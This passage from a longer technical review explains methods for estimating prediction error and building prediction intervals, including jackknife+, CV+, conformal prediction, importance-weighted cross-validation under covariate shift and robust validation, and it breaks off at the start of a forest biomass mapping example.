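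In the proof, we treat the new case as one of n + 1 cases. For every pair of cases, we fit the model without either one and see which has the larger error. We call a case strange if it has the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its n comparisons.

1. If the interval misses the new response, the new case is strange. A response above the upper end exceeds f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ for at least (1 − α)(n + 1) training cases i. For each of these, the new case has a larger error under f₋ᵢ than case i has, and neither case helped to fit f₋ᵢ. The same argument works for a response below the lower end.
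2. Only a few cases can be strange. Suppose there are s of them. Each fails to have the larger error in at most α(n + 1) − 1 comparisons. Every one of the s(s − 1)/2 pairs of strange cases includes such a failure, so s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(α(n + 1) − 1), which gives s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1.
3. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is no more likely to be strange than any other. Its probability of being strange is therefore below 2α.

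With 99 training cases and α = 0.1, at most 19 of the 100 cases can be strange. The factor of 2 arises because each pair of cases has its own model, so the comparisons can form a cycle in which A has a larger error than B, B than C, and C than A. If one model predicted all the cases, their errors would have a single order, and at most ten could be strange.

Split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses a single model in this way. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data and computes residuals on the rest, called the calibration set. The interval is the prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest of those residuals, where k now depends on the size of the calibration set. Coverage is at least 1 − α, but the model is fitted to fewer cases.

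CV+ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n), and the exact bound is usually a little higher. With ten folds, 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the exact bound is 78.2%. Barber and colleagues adapted part of this result from work by Vladimir Vovk and co-authors on cross-conformal prediction, a closely related method whose prediction sets always lie inside the CV+ interval.

The plain jackknife has no such guarantee, because it breaks the symmetry in step 1. It compares the error of a model fitted to n cases with residuals from models fitted to n − 1. Barber and colleagues constructed an artificial procedure that is always less accurate with n cases than with n − 1, which gives the jackknife zero coverage. They also built an example in which the jackknife+ has coverage close to 1 − 2α in large samples, so the factor of 2 cannot be removed from the theorem. A wider variant, jackknife-minmax,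 guarantees 1 − α by adding the k-th smallest residual to the highest of the fold predictions and subtracting it from the lowest.

All these probabilities are averages over training sets as well as new cases, much as Err averages over the fits an analyst might have obtained. For split conformal prediction, Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, bounded how much coverage varies between calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, there is a 95% probability of drawing a calibration set whose intervals have a true coverage of at least 86.1%. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) cites a similar bound for CV+, and one for the jackknife+ that requires a stable fitting procedure.

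### Experiments against the plain jackknife

Barber and colleagues compared the jackknife and the jackknife+ on simulated linear regressions with 100 training cases and between 5 and 200 inputs, aiming for 90% coverage. They fitted each regression by least squares, choosing the solution with the smallest coefficients when many fitted equally well. With fewer than about 100 inputs, the two methods gave nearly identical intervals with the right coverage. With 100 inputs, where removing one case can change the fit drastically, the jackknife covered only about half of the new responses, while the jackknife+ still covered 90% with only slightly wider intervals. With many more inputs than cases, the fit became stable again and the two methods agreed.

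They also drew training samples of 200 from three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 American communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts, and the use of medical services by 33,005 people. They tried ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on each dataset, with 20 random samples per combination. Both methods came very close to 90% coverage, and the jackknife+ intervals were slightly wider for the less stable procedures.

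| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Typical coverage | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | None | Below 1 − α | 1 |
| Jackknife | None | About 1 − α, lower if the fit is unstable | n + 1 |
| Jackknife+ | 1 − 2α | About 1 − α | n |
| K-fold CV+ | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) | 1 − α or slightly more | K |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1 − α | Above 1 − α | n |
| Split conformal | 1 − α | About 1 − α | 1 |

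Stability explains why the jackknife+ usually does better than its guarantee. If dropping one case rarely changes the prediction at a new input, f₋ᵢ(x) is nearly the same as f(x), and both versions of the jackknife have coverage of about 1 − α. For instance, a prediction that averages the K nearest neighbours changes only if the dropped case is one of the K, which has probability K/n. The plain jackknife then covers at least 1 − α − 2√(K/n), whatever the data. With five neighbours, 50,000 cases and a 90% target, this lower bound is 88%.

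### Why the width hardly depends on the input

The ends of the jackknife+ interval come from the values

f₋ᵢ(x) ± Rᵢ = f(x) + [f₋ᵢ(x) − f(x)] ± Rᵢ.

The residuals Rᵢ are the same for every x, so only the term in square brackets can change the interval's width from one input to another. That term measures how much the prediction at x moves when case i is left out. Wherever the fold models agree, the interval has the same width, however noisy the responses are there.

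In the example with 900 training cases in region A and 100 in region B, dropping one case moves the mean in B by about 0.03 and the mean in A by much less, so the 95% jackknife+ interval is about ±2.5 in both regions. Like the interval of ±2.63 computed from the cross-validation score, it covers nearly all responses in A but only about 60% in B.

Disagreement among fold models shows where the fit depends heavily on a few cases, as at x = 10 in the five-point example, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share. The fold models in that example are all straight lines, so none can follow a curve. The interval at x = 10 ends at 14.0, below the smoothing spline's prediction of 16.6 and the quadratic's 29.3. The coverage guarantee does not apply to inputs chosen from outside the training distribution, although weighted conformal prediction can restore it for a known covariate shift.

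### No distribution-free guarantee at a single input

Someone who acts on a single prediction wants pointwise coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient whose doctor predicts how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the range for that patient is wrong, accurate ranges for other patients do not make up for it.

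When the inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee intervals with at least 1 − α coverage at almost every x for every possible distribution. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Any method with this guarantee would have to give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, even for data from a simple, well-behaved distribution.

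No finite interval can safely guarantee coverage at a single input for every distribution, because a finite sample of continuous inputs never repeats the same x. Suppose a method trained on 1,000 cases gives a finite interval at some input. Take a region around that input so small that a new case falls in it with a probability of one in a million. At least 99.9% of training samples include no case from the region. A second distribution could be identical except that responses inside the region are spread over a range thousands of times as wide as the interval. The training data would nearly always look the same, so the method would give the same interval, which would almost always miss responses in the region, even though the guarantee has to hold for the second distribution too.

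The argument fails if the same x recurs with positive probability. For example, if the only input is a label, A or B, an analyst can compute separate residual quantiles for A and B and get the right coverage in both. The argument can also fail under assumptions about the distribution. Vovk notes that useful intervals with pointwise coverage exist for linear regression with normal noise. Lei and Wasserman constructed intervals whose coverage approaches the target at every input as the sample grows, if the distribution is sufficiently smooth. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several similar impossibility results for distribution-free inference on the conditional mean or median, so Wahba's method needs its smoothness assumption.

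A natural compromise seems to be to require coverage over groups instead of at single inputs, for example 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage achieve this. They miss 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss falls in one group with a 10% share, the miss rate in that group is 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method with the same guarantee can do essentially better in average interval length.

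With normal errors, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% ones, which may be tolerable. But for groups that make up only 1% of cases, the required marginal coverage is 99.95%. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 1,999 calibration cases to give a finite interval, and the width depends on the largest residuals.

The requirement is so strict because it covers arbitrary groups, such as a collection of unrelated patients. Barber and colleagues showed that narrower intervals are possible if the groups have simple shapes, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. If the number of input variables is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group, a modified split conformal method comes close to the best interval of its kind. If the number of input variables is more than twice the number of cases, a slightly stronger version of the requirement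 is as hard to meet for these groups as for arbitrary ones.

### Intervals from estimated quantiles

Conformalised quantile regression makes the width depend on x by first estimating how the spread of the responses varies. Quantile regression fits a curve to a chosen percentile of the response instead of the mean, by penalising errors above and below the curve differently. For the 95th percentile, an error of a given size costs 19 times as much if the response is above the curve as if it is below. As Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe it, the method then corrects the estimated curves on held-out data:

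1. Fit a lower curve l(x) and an upper curve u(x) to the training part, for instance at the 5th and 95th percentiles.
2. For each calibration case, compute Eᵢ, the larger of l(xᵢ) − yᵢ and yᵢ − u(xᵢ). It is positive if the response lies outside the curves and negative if it lies between them.
3. Let c be the k-th smallest Eᵢ, with k as in split conformal prediction. The interval is [l(x) − c, u(x) + c].

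The marginal coverage is at least 1 − α even if the quantile curves are poorly estimated. In a simulated example where the noise varied strongly with the input, ordinary split conformal intervals all had a length of 2.91. Dividing the residuals by an estimate of their local size reduced the average length to 2.86, while the quantile method reduced it to 1.99. All three methods covered about 91% of the responses, against a target of 90%.

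The correction c is the same for all inputs, so all local information comes from the estimated curves. Accurate curves would give 95% coverage in both regions A and B. If the regression missed the difference in spread, the curves would be equally far apart in both regions, and c would correct only the average coverage. Pointwise coverage therefore relies on the assumption that the quantile regression is accurate at x. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) proves that the intervals are efficient in large samples under additional assumptions, so the guarantee for individual inputs is only asymptotic.

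*Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026), an atmospheric application, adopts the method because ordinary split conformal prediction implicitly assumes the same spread of residuals at every input.

### Coverage over chosen groups and shifts

Another way is to specify in advance the groups that matter. Vovk's conditional predictors compute a separate threshold from the calibration cases in each group, which guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group. Vovk tested the idea on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. With a single threshold, the average error rate over eight runs was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. With separate thresholds, it was 5.1% for genuine email and 5.2% for spam. Vovk recommends that a typical group have at least about 100 cases.

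These groups cannot overlap, so an analyst who wants coverage both by age and by sex has to divide the data into every combination. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction. They start from the fact that an interval C(x) has exactly 1 − α coverage at almost every input if and only if

E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function f, where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If f is constant, the condition is marginal coverage. If f equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is coverage within that group. And if f is the importance weight w(x) of a covariate shift, it is marginal coverage after that shift. No method can satisfy the condition for all functions, but the analyst can choose a limited class of them.

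The method replaces the single residual threshold with a function of x from the chosen class, which it fits to the calibration residuals by quantile regression. The fit also includes the new case, with a trial value for its unknown residual, and the interval contains every response whose residual is no larger than the resulting threshold. Treating the new case like the others makes the guarantee hold in finite samples. For a finite list of groups, the coverage in group G is at least 1 − α, and if the residuals have a continuous distribution it exceeds 1 − α by no more than

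(number of groups) / [(n + 1) × share of cases in G],

where n is the size of the calibration set. With the two groups A and B and 1,000 calibration cases, a nominal 95% interval covers between 95% and 97% of the responses in B.

Gibbs and colleagues tested this on the crime data, using 650 communities to fit the model, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They aimed for 90% coverage when weighting communities by the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. Across 200 random splits, their method met the target under every weighting, while split conformal prediction met it only on average over all communities. Conformalised quantile regression also deviated from the target under some weightings, but it can be combined with their method by replacing its single correction c with the adaptive threshold.

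The guarantee depends on the analyst having named the relevant groups or shifts, and on the response given the input having the same distribution as before. It requires no assumptions about noise or smoothness. Coverage can still vary within a group. For very flexible classes of functions, the method has to penalise complexity and no longer reaches the exact target, but it can estimate how far coverage is from that target. In the crime data, it estimated that coverage would be below the target for communities with older residents and above it for those with high incomes. These estimates matched the coverage in the test data at the two inputs checked.

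*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) raises two practical objections. The analyst must know precisely which shifts to expect, and the method's prediction sets were much larger than the best possible ones in the paper's experiments. The paper attributes the larger sets partly to the stronger guarantee. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) likewise describes reweighting conditions of this kind as only a partial way around the impossibility result.

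### Models of local error

Engineers often need an error estimate for a surrogate model, a fast approximation to an expensive computer simulation. The simulation usually has no random noise, so the whole error is the distance between the surrogate and the simulation at the chosen input. Ben Salem, Roustant and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Prediction Distribution for Surrogate Models*, estimate it from the spread of the leave-one-out predictions at x:

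variance at x = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) [f₋ᵢ(x) − m(x)]²,

where m(x) is the weighted mean of the predictions. These weights are not importance weights. They add up to 1, and wᵢ(x) is proportional to 1 − exp(−dᵢ²/ρ²), where dᵢ is the distance from x to training input i and ρ sets the scale. A model fitted without a nearby case therefore gets little weight, since it lacks information that the full model has. If the surrogate passes through every training point, the estimated error there is close to zero.

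The method assumes that the differences among the leave-one-out models resemble the error of the full model. This is a strong assumption because the formula uses only the predictions at x and ignores the sizes of the held-out residuals. For the five-point straight line, the estimated standard deviation at x = 10 is about 1.4, which does not account for the possibility that the relation might curve. Ben Salem and colleagues point out that the variance can fall to zero at inputs without data. When they use it to decide where to run the next simulation, they add a term that grows with the distance from the existing points.

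GeoQ is a more recent method that learns from the held-out errors themselves. Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, start from a bound that follows from the triangle inequality. If the simulation changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and the surrogate by at most L₂, then

error at x ≤ error at x₀ + (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x₀ to x.

Such a bound is safe but often very loose. Suppose the five responses are noise-free and the true function never rises or falls by more than 3 per unit. The straight line has a slope of 1.2 and an error of 0.6 at x = 4. Its error can grow by at most 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 per unit, so at x = 10 it is at most 0.6 + 4.2 × 6 = 25.8.

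GeoQ replaces the worst-case term with one estimated from data. The analyst divides the data into folds that lie apart from one another, so that predicting a held-out fold involves some extrapolation, and fits an auxiliary surrogate for each fold. Quantile regression estimates how far the error at a held-out point exceeds the average error at its nearest neighbours, given the point's distance and direction from those neighbours. The error estimate for a new input is the average error at the nearest data points plus this excess. GeoQ does not change the surrogate that the engineer uses.

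Nguyen and colleagues applied GeoQ to problems that included chaotic dynamics and medium-range weather forecasts. The local information depends on the assumptions that error grows with distance around the new input much as it did between the folds, and that the chosen distance measure reflects changes in the error. A support score flags new inputs that lie in an unfamiliar position relative to the data, but it cannot detect a conditional shift because it depends only on inputs. The method also assumes that the training data and the new cases come from the same simulation or data source.

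## Reweighting the validation errors when the inputs shift

Cross-validation records each held-out loss at a known input, so an analyst who knows how the inputs will be distributed in deployment can give more weight to the losses at inputs that will become more common. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) made this a general method in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. The method corrects the score for covariate shift, but the weights have to come from outside the training sample, and a few cases may determine most of the result.

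### Why the weighted score is almost unbiased

Statisticians first used such weights for fitting. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, multiplied each case's log-likelihood by its importance weight, so that the fitted model would suit the deployment inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues applied the same weights to the held-out losses:

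IWCV = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(xᵢ)), with w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p and q are the densities of the training and deployment inputs. For the leave-one-out version, the proof takes four steps:

1. Take the model fitted without case i. Because the cases are independent, its expected loss on case i, given the input x, is its conditional risk r(x).
2. Averaged over the training inputs, the weighted loss is ∫ w(x) r(x) p(x) dx.
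3. Since w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the training density cancels and leaves ∫ r(x) q(x) dx. This is the model's generalisation error in deployment.
4. The same holds for every case, so the expected score is the average deployment error of models fitted to n − 1 cases. The score is only "almost" unbiased because the final model uses all n.

Step 3 needs three assumptions. The response given the input must have the same distribution in deployment as in training, or r(x) would change. Every input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in training, or p would be zero in part of the integral and could not cancel. The analyst must also know the weights. The proof assumes nothing about the loss, the model or the fitting method, so it also covers classification errors and neural networks. Earlier corrections applied only to likelihoods or linear regression.

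When regions A and B exchange their shares, the weights of 1/9 and 9 give an expected score of

0.9 × (1/9) × 1 + 0.1 × 9 × 9 = 8.2,

which is the correct deployment error, instead of 1.8. The training sample could not have supplied these weights, because it contains no information about q. The analyst needs a known sampling plan, population statistics or a sample of deployment inputs. The inputs do not need to have responses attached.

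### What 100 weighted cases are worth

An unbiased score can still be very imprecise. Suppose the losses are independent and all have variance v. The weighted average Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ then has variance v Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², while an unweighted average of m losses has variance v/m. The two are equal if

m = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

This m is the effective sample size. In large samples it is close to n/E[w²], because the weights average 1. With 90 cases in A and 10 in B, it is

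(90 × 1/9 + 10 × 9)² / (90 × 1/81 + 10 × 81) = 10,000/811 ≈ 12.

The ten cases from B carry 90% of the weight, so the score is little better than an average of those ten.

The formula is a rule of thumb, because losses rarely have the same variance everywhere. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, give the exact variance for a fixed model:

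(1/n) (E_q[w L²] − R²),

where R is the deployment error and E_q is an average over deployment cases. If the errors in both regions are normal, the score of 8.2 has a standard deviation of 4.4 with 100 training cases. With 100 labelled deployment cases it would be 1.2. By this measure, the training cases are worth only eight deployment cases, because the losses vary most where the weights are largest.

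With continuous inputs, the variance of the reweighted score can be infinite. In Kouw and Loog's example, a single normal input has a standard deviation of 0.75 in training and 1 in deployment. E[w²] is then 1.59, so 100 weighted cases are worth about 63 unweighted ones. If the training standard deviation were below about 0.71, both E[w²] and the score's variance would be infinite. E[w²] also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For ten independent inputs that each shift from 0.75 to 1, it is 1.59 to the tenth power, or about 104, so 10,000 weighted cases are worth about 96 unweighted ones.

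The analyst can flatten the weights by raising them to a power τ between 0 and 1. With τ = ½, the weights in A and B become ⅓ and 3, and the effective sample size rises from 12 to 36. But even when divided by the sum of the weights, the score then estimates 5.0 instead of 8.2. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) proposes a validation estimate for deep networks that stays unbiased and has a tighter variance bound than the ordinary weighted score.

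### When a region is missing from the training data

Now suppose that the training data contain no cases from B, although 90% of deployment cases will come from there. Every training case comes from A and has a weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1. If the error in A is 1, the weighted score will be about 0.1, while the deployment error is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the unknown error in B. The unweighted score would be about 1, which is closer to the deployment error if the error in B is above 0.5.

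The average weight should be close to 1, so the average of 0.1 here is a warning that only 10% of deployment inputs fall where there are training data. The warning disappears if the analyst rescales the weights to average 1, and several methods of estimating weights do this automatically. It is therefore better to compare the training and deployment inputs directly.

Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge the limit in a footnote. Their method is for "weak" extrapolation, into regions where training cases are few but not absent.

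### Three experiments

Sugiyama and colleagues tested the score by using it to choose how strongly to weight the training examples when fitting a model. They raised the weights to a power τ, from 0 (ordinary fitting) to 1 (full weighting) in steps of 0.1, and chose τ by ten-fold cross-validation. Full weighting removes the bias of the fit but can make it unstable, so an intermediate value is often best.

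In the first experiment, they fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points on a curve. The training inputs had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the deployment inputs had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The n/E[w²] formula gives an effective sample size of only about ten. The second experiment was a classification problem with two inputs and 500 training cases. They repeated both experiments 1,000 times with known weights, and found similar results when they estimated the densities from the data.

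The third experiment used brain recordings from a brain-computer interface, which lets a person operate a device by imagining or preparing movements. The 14 datasets came from five people, and each dataset had 280 labelled training trials. Brain signals drift between sessions, so the researchers estimated the deployment density from unlabelled trials in the first half of a later session and tested on the second half.

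| Error in deployment | Best τ in hindsight | τ from weighted score | τ from ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, mean squared error | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.356 |
| Two-input classification | 9.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| Brain signals, average of 14 datasets | 18.2% | 18.9% | 19.1% |

Reweighting greatly improved the straight line's predictions. Noise alone contributes 0.0625 to the error, and using the weighted score brought the error close to that minimum. Ten effective cases were enough to choose between the candidate lines because the lines differed so much in the deployment region.

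On the brain signals, the weighted score did better than the ordinary one in three datasets and tied in the other eleven. The largest difference was 1.3 percentage points, or one or two trials in a test set of 112. Ordinary fitting had an average error of 19.6%, and the weighted method did better than it in five datasets and worse in one. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because nobody knows whether the drift was a pure covariate shift.

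### Estimating the weights

Analysts seldom know the weights exactly. The obvious way to estimate them is to fit a density to the training inputs and another to the deployment inputs, then divide. This is fragile, because a small error in a tiny denominator can produce a huge weight. Most later methods estimate the ratio directly:

- Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the weighted training inputs resemble the deployment inputs in the averages of a large family of functions.
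- The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) chooses the weights under which the reweighted training density gives the deployment inputs the highest likelihood.
- Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error in the ratio itself.
- A classifier can learn to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability s of coming from deployment, its weight is s/(1 − s).

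Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, report that such estimates become much less accurate when the distributions are far apart. One remedy is to construct a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the results. Another is to replace p in the denominator with a mixture of p and q, which bounds the weights but introduces some bias.

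Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) avoid individual weights in *Stratified Learning*. They estimate each case's propensity score, which is its probability of belonging to the training data given its inputs, and sort the cases into five groups by that score. Within a group, the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions, so the analyst can fit and cross-validate a separate model for each group in the usual way. Some bias remains within the groups, but no single case can dominate the result. If a group has too few training cases, the analyst has to add some from neighbouring groups.

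### Skewed scores and badly chosen penalties

Even with exact weights, the score is usually too low in small samples. Suppose the training sample for regions A and B has only ten cases. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, none comes from B, and the weighted score is then around 0.1. Rare samples with several cases from B give scores far above 8.2, which raise the average over all samples to the right value.

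Kouw and Loog found the same pattern in their example with standard deviations of 0.75 and 1. They drew 10,000 datasets for each sample size and scored a fixed classifier. With two cases per dataset, about two thirds of the scores were below the average. In the paper's abstract, they mistakenly write that most datasets give overestimates. They then used the score to set a regularisation parameter. At the smallest sample size, the datasets with low scores led to values that were too high, and the others to values that were too low. With 32 or more cases, the difference had almost vanished. They expect problems with more inputs to need more data.

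Earlier experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, showed a more persistent failure. They used validation to choose the ridge penalty of a classifier trained on 100 cases. The deployment inputs were more spread out than the training inputs, with a variance parameter of 4 rather than 1.

| Validation method | Average penalty chosen |
|---|---|
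| Unweighted | 4 |
| Kernel mean matching | −14 |
| KLIEP | 17 |
| Ratio of fitted normal densities | 58 |
| Nearest-neighbour weights | 64 |
| True density ratio | 77 |
| Labelled deployment data | 296 |

Weighting by the true ratio did best among the weighted methods, but the penalty it selected was on average only about a quarter of the best penalty. The proof of unbiasedness still holds, because it concerns the expected score for each penalty, not which penalty scores lowest in one sample. The deployment inputs here also have heavier tails than the training inputs, which makes E[w²] infinite.

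They repeated the test on heart-disease records from hospitals in Cleveland, Virginia, Hungary and Switzerland, using one hospital for training and another for deployment. In seven of the twelve pairs, the best penalty was 500, the highest value they allowed. In every pair, the penalties selected by each weighting method averaged 44 or less. The hospitals may also have differed in how symptoms related to disease, a difference that weighting the inputs cannot correct.

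### Why the best penalty changes

The best ridge penalty depends on which inputs vary most in deployment. Suppose a regression has two uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1 in training. The first has a true coefficient of 1 and the second has no effect. If the least-squares estimate of each coefficient has a sampling variance of 0.25, ridge regression multiplies both estimates by roughly 1/(1 + λ), and the best penalty is

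λ = 0.25 (t₁ + t₂)/t₁,

where t₁ and t₂ are the variances of the inputs in deployment. Without a shift, λ is 0.5. If the useless input varies nine times as much in deployment, λ rises to 2.5, because noise in its coefficient now does more harm.

The best penalty can even be negative, which inflates the coefficients instead of shrinking them. In the same example, if the inputs do not shift but the first coefficient doubles to 2 in deployment, the best λ is −0.25. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) establishes general conditions for the sign of the best penalty under arbitrary shifts. It shows that the best penalty can be negative under covariate shift alone or under a change in the regression relation alone, even when there are fewer inputs than cases or when the training inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The conditions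 depend on how the true coefficients align with the directions in which the training and deployment inputs vary, so an analyst cannot check them with training data alone.

### When the fit needs no weights

Weighted fitting is often unnecessary when the model is sufficiently rich. Suppose the true relation is y = x² without noise, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and the deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. The best straight line for the training inputs is 2x − 0.67, and its mean squared error in deployment is 0.089. Weighted fitting gives 3x − 2.17 and reduces that error to 0.0056. But if the model class includes quadratics, both methods recover x² exactly, and weighting only discards half of the data.

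The same reasoning applies to maximum likelihood. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument that goes back to Shimodaira. If the model class contains the true distribution, the true parameter has the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so it also has the highest expected log-likelihood averaged over inputs under any density.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extended this to kernel ridge regression, a flexible method whose kernel determines the class of functions it can fit. If the class contains the true function, the fit converges to that function with or without weights. Otherwise, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and the weighted fit to the best approximation for the deployment inputs. This helps to explain why very large models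 are often more robust to covariate shift, since a richer class usually comes closer to containing the true function. The paper also proved that capping the largest weights at a suitable level can speed up the weighted fit's convergence.

None of these results makes weights unnecessary in validation. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* points out that an overly complex model has a high variance, so the analyst still has to choose how complex the model should be, and the ordinary cross-validation score is a biased basis for that choice. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) gives one exception, showing that an unweighted criterion can be used to choose how many inputs to include in a linear regression if the full model is correct and the shift is moderate. Even then, an estimate of the deployment error needs some correction, because the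 noise may differ between inputs, as in regions A and B.

### Predicting the error from the new inputs

An analyst who trusts a model of the response can estimate the deployment error without weights. The method of Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, uses the deployment inputs directly:

1. Fit the model to the training data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate new responses, including noise, at both the training and the deployment inputs.
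3. Refit the model to the simulated training responses and measure its error on the simulated deployment responses.
4. Repeat many times and average the errors.

The target is Err_X for the deployment distribution, which is the error on that distribution averaged over possible training responses. A second version simulates only the difference between this error and the error at the training inputs, then adds that difference to a separate estimate of the error at the training inputs.

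For least squares with a correct linear model and centred inputs, the answer has a closed form:

Err_X = σ² + (σ²/n) tr(S⁻¹Σ),

where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, Σ that of the deployment inputs and σ² the noise variance. If the two matrices are the same, the trace is the number of inputs p. With 100 cases and 10 inputs, the error is then 1.1σ². If every input has four times the variance in deployment, it is 1.4σ².

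This method does not require the two sets of inputs to overlap. For the straight line fitted to five points, the same calculation gives an expected squared error of 7.6σ² at x = 10, but only if the relation remains linear.

Xu and Tibshirani compared their method with ordinary cross-validation, not with the weighted version. In simulations of covariate shift, the average bias of ordinary cross-validation was 45% to 77% of the true error. The average bias of the new method was about 6% for least squares, 4% to 12% for the lasso and 11% to 37% for logistic regression. Individual estimates from the new method were off by much more than this bias, missing the true error by 33% to 49% on average, compared with 45% to 77% for ordinary cross-validation.

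When the researchers made about a fifth of the inputs in a logistic regression act through their squares, none of the estimates came close to the true error under shift. They then predicted violent crime rates in American states from 42 demographic variables, training on one group of states and testing on a deliberately different group. The mean squared error of the error estimate was 0.90 for cross-validation and between 0.56 and 0.71 for the other methods. When they split the records at random, all the methods were about equally accurate.

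### Guarding against a set of possible shifts

The corrections so far require information about the deployment inputs. Without it, the analyst can specify a set of possible shifts and prepare for the worst of them. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for prediction intervals. The paper first shows why this matters, using random forests on nine regression datasets. When the researchers reweighted the test cases along the direction in which the inputs varied most, nominal 95% intervals often had too little coverage, even for small shifts.

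Their method starts from the absolute errors on held-out cases. It considers every distribution of errors whose divergence from the original one is at most ρ. With the chi-squared divergence, this means

½ E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ,

where w is the ratio of the new density of errors to the old one. A limit on the shift in the cases themselves implies the same limit for the errors. The worst possible quantile in this set turns out to be an ordinary quantile of the old errors at a higher level β, which solves

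β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) = 1 − α,

where α is the acceptable miss rate. The interval is the prediction plus or minus that quantile. If the true shift is no larger than ρ, its coverage is at least 1 − α, apart from a small-sample correction. If the shift is somewhat larger, coverage degrades gradually.

For regions A and B with normal errors and a target of 95%, the widths are as follows.

| Share of cases from B in deployment | Radius ρ that includes this shift | Quantile level β | Robust interval | Interval if the shift is known |
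|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 0 | 95% | ±2.5 | ±2.5 |
| 16% | 0.02 | 97.9% | ±3.8 | ±3.1 |
| 90% | 3.56 | 99.97% | ±8.8 | ±5.7 |

The robust intervals are wider because they allow for every shift of the given size, including shifts that concentrate on the largest errors in both regions. In the last row, their coverage after the reversal is 99.7%, well above the target. A quantile that extreme also requires about 2,900 held-out cases.

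Unlike importance weighting, the method can protect against a change in the response given the input, as long as the change in the errors is small enough. But the analyst has to choose ρ, which limits how different the future can be, and the divergence, which determines which differences count as large. For example, if B is missing from the training data, the old errors have variance 1 and most of the new ones have variance 9. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is infinite, so no finite ρ includes this shift.

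Cauchois and colleagues suggest choosing ρ by finding where coverage is low in the existing data. They draw random directions in the space of inputs and, for each one, find the band of inputs with the lowest coverage, considering only bands that hold at least a chosen share of the cases. They then raise ρ until, for most directions, coverage in the worst band reaches the target. A version that needs less computation regresses the errors on the inputs to find a single bad direction.

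This procedure uses only the held-out data. Its main assumption is that future shifts will be no worse than moving all the cases into one of these bands, and the data cannot justify that. The analyst must also choose the minimum share of cases in a band. If that share is 20%, region B is too small to be a band by itself, and the search will understate how poor coverage could become if B grew.

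## Forest biomass maps: random folds against held-out regions

An analyst can make each test resemble the predictions the model will make in use by choosing which cases to hold out together, instead of reweighting the held-out losses. Ecologists disagree about how to do this for maps. A central case in the dispute is a model of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) found that the model explained half of the variation in biomass when they used random folds and almost none when they held out whole regions.

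### One model, two scores

Ploton and colleagues used inventories of 113 logging concessions in five central African countries, covering 191,563 plots and 11.8 million trees. They combined the plots into map pixels one kilometre wide and kept the 28,225 pixels that had at least three plots and stable forest cover. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted each pixel's biomass from 36 variables. Nine came from the MODIS satellite instruments, and 27 described climate, terrain and soil.

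| Test | R² | Root mean squared error, tonnes per hectare |
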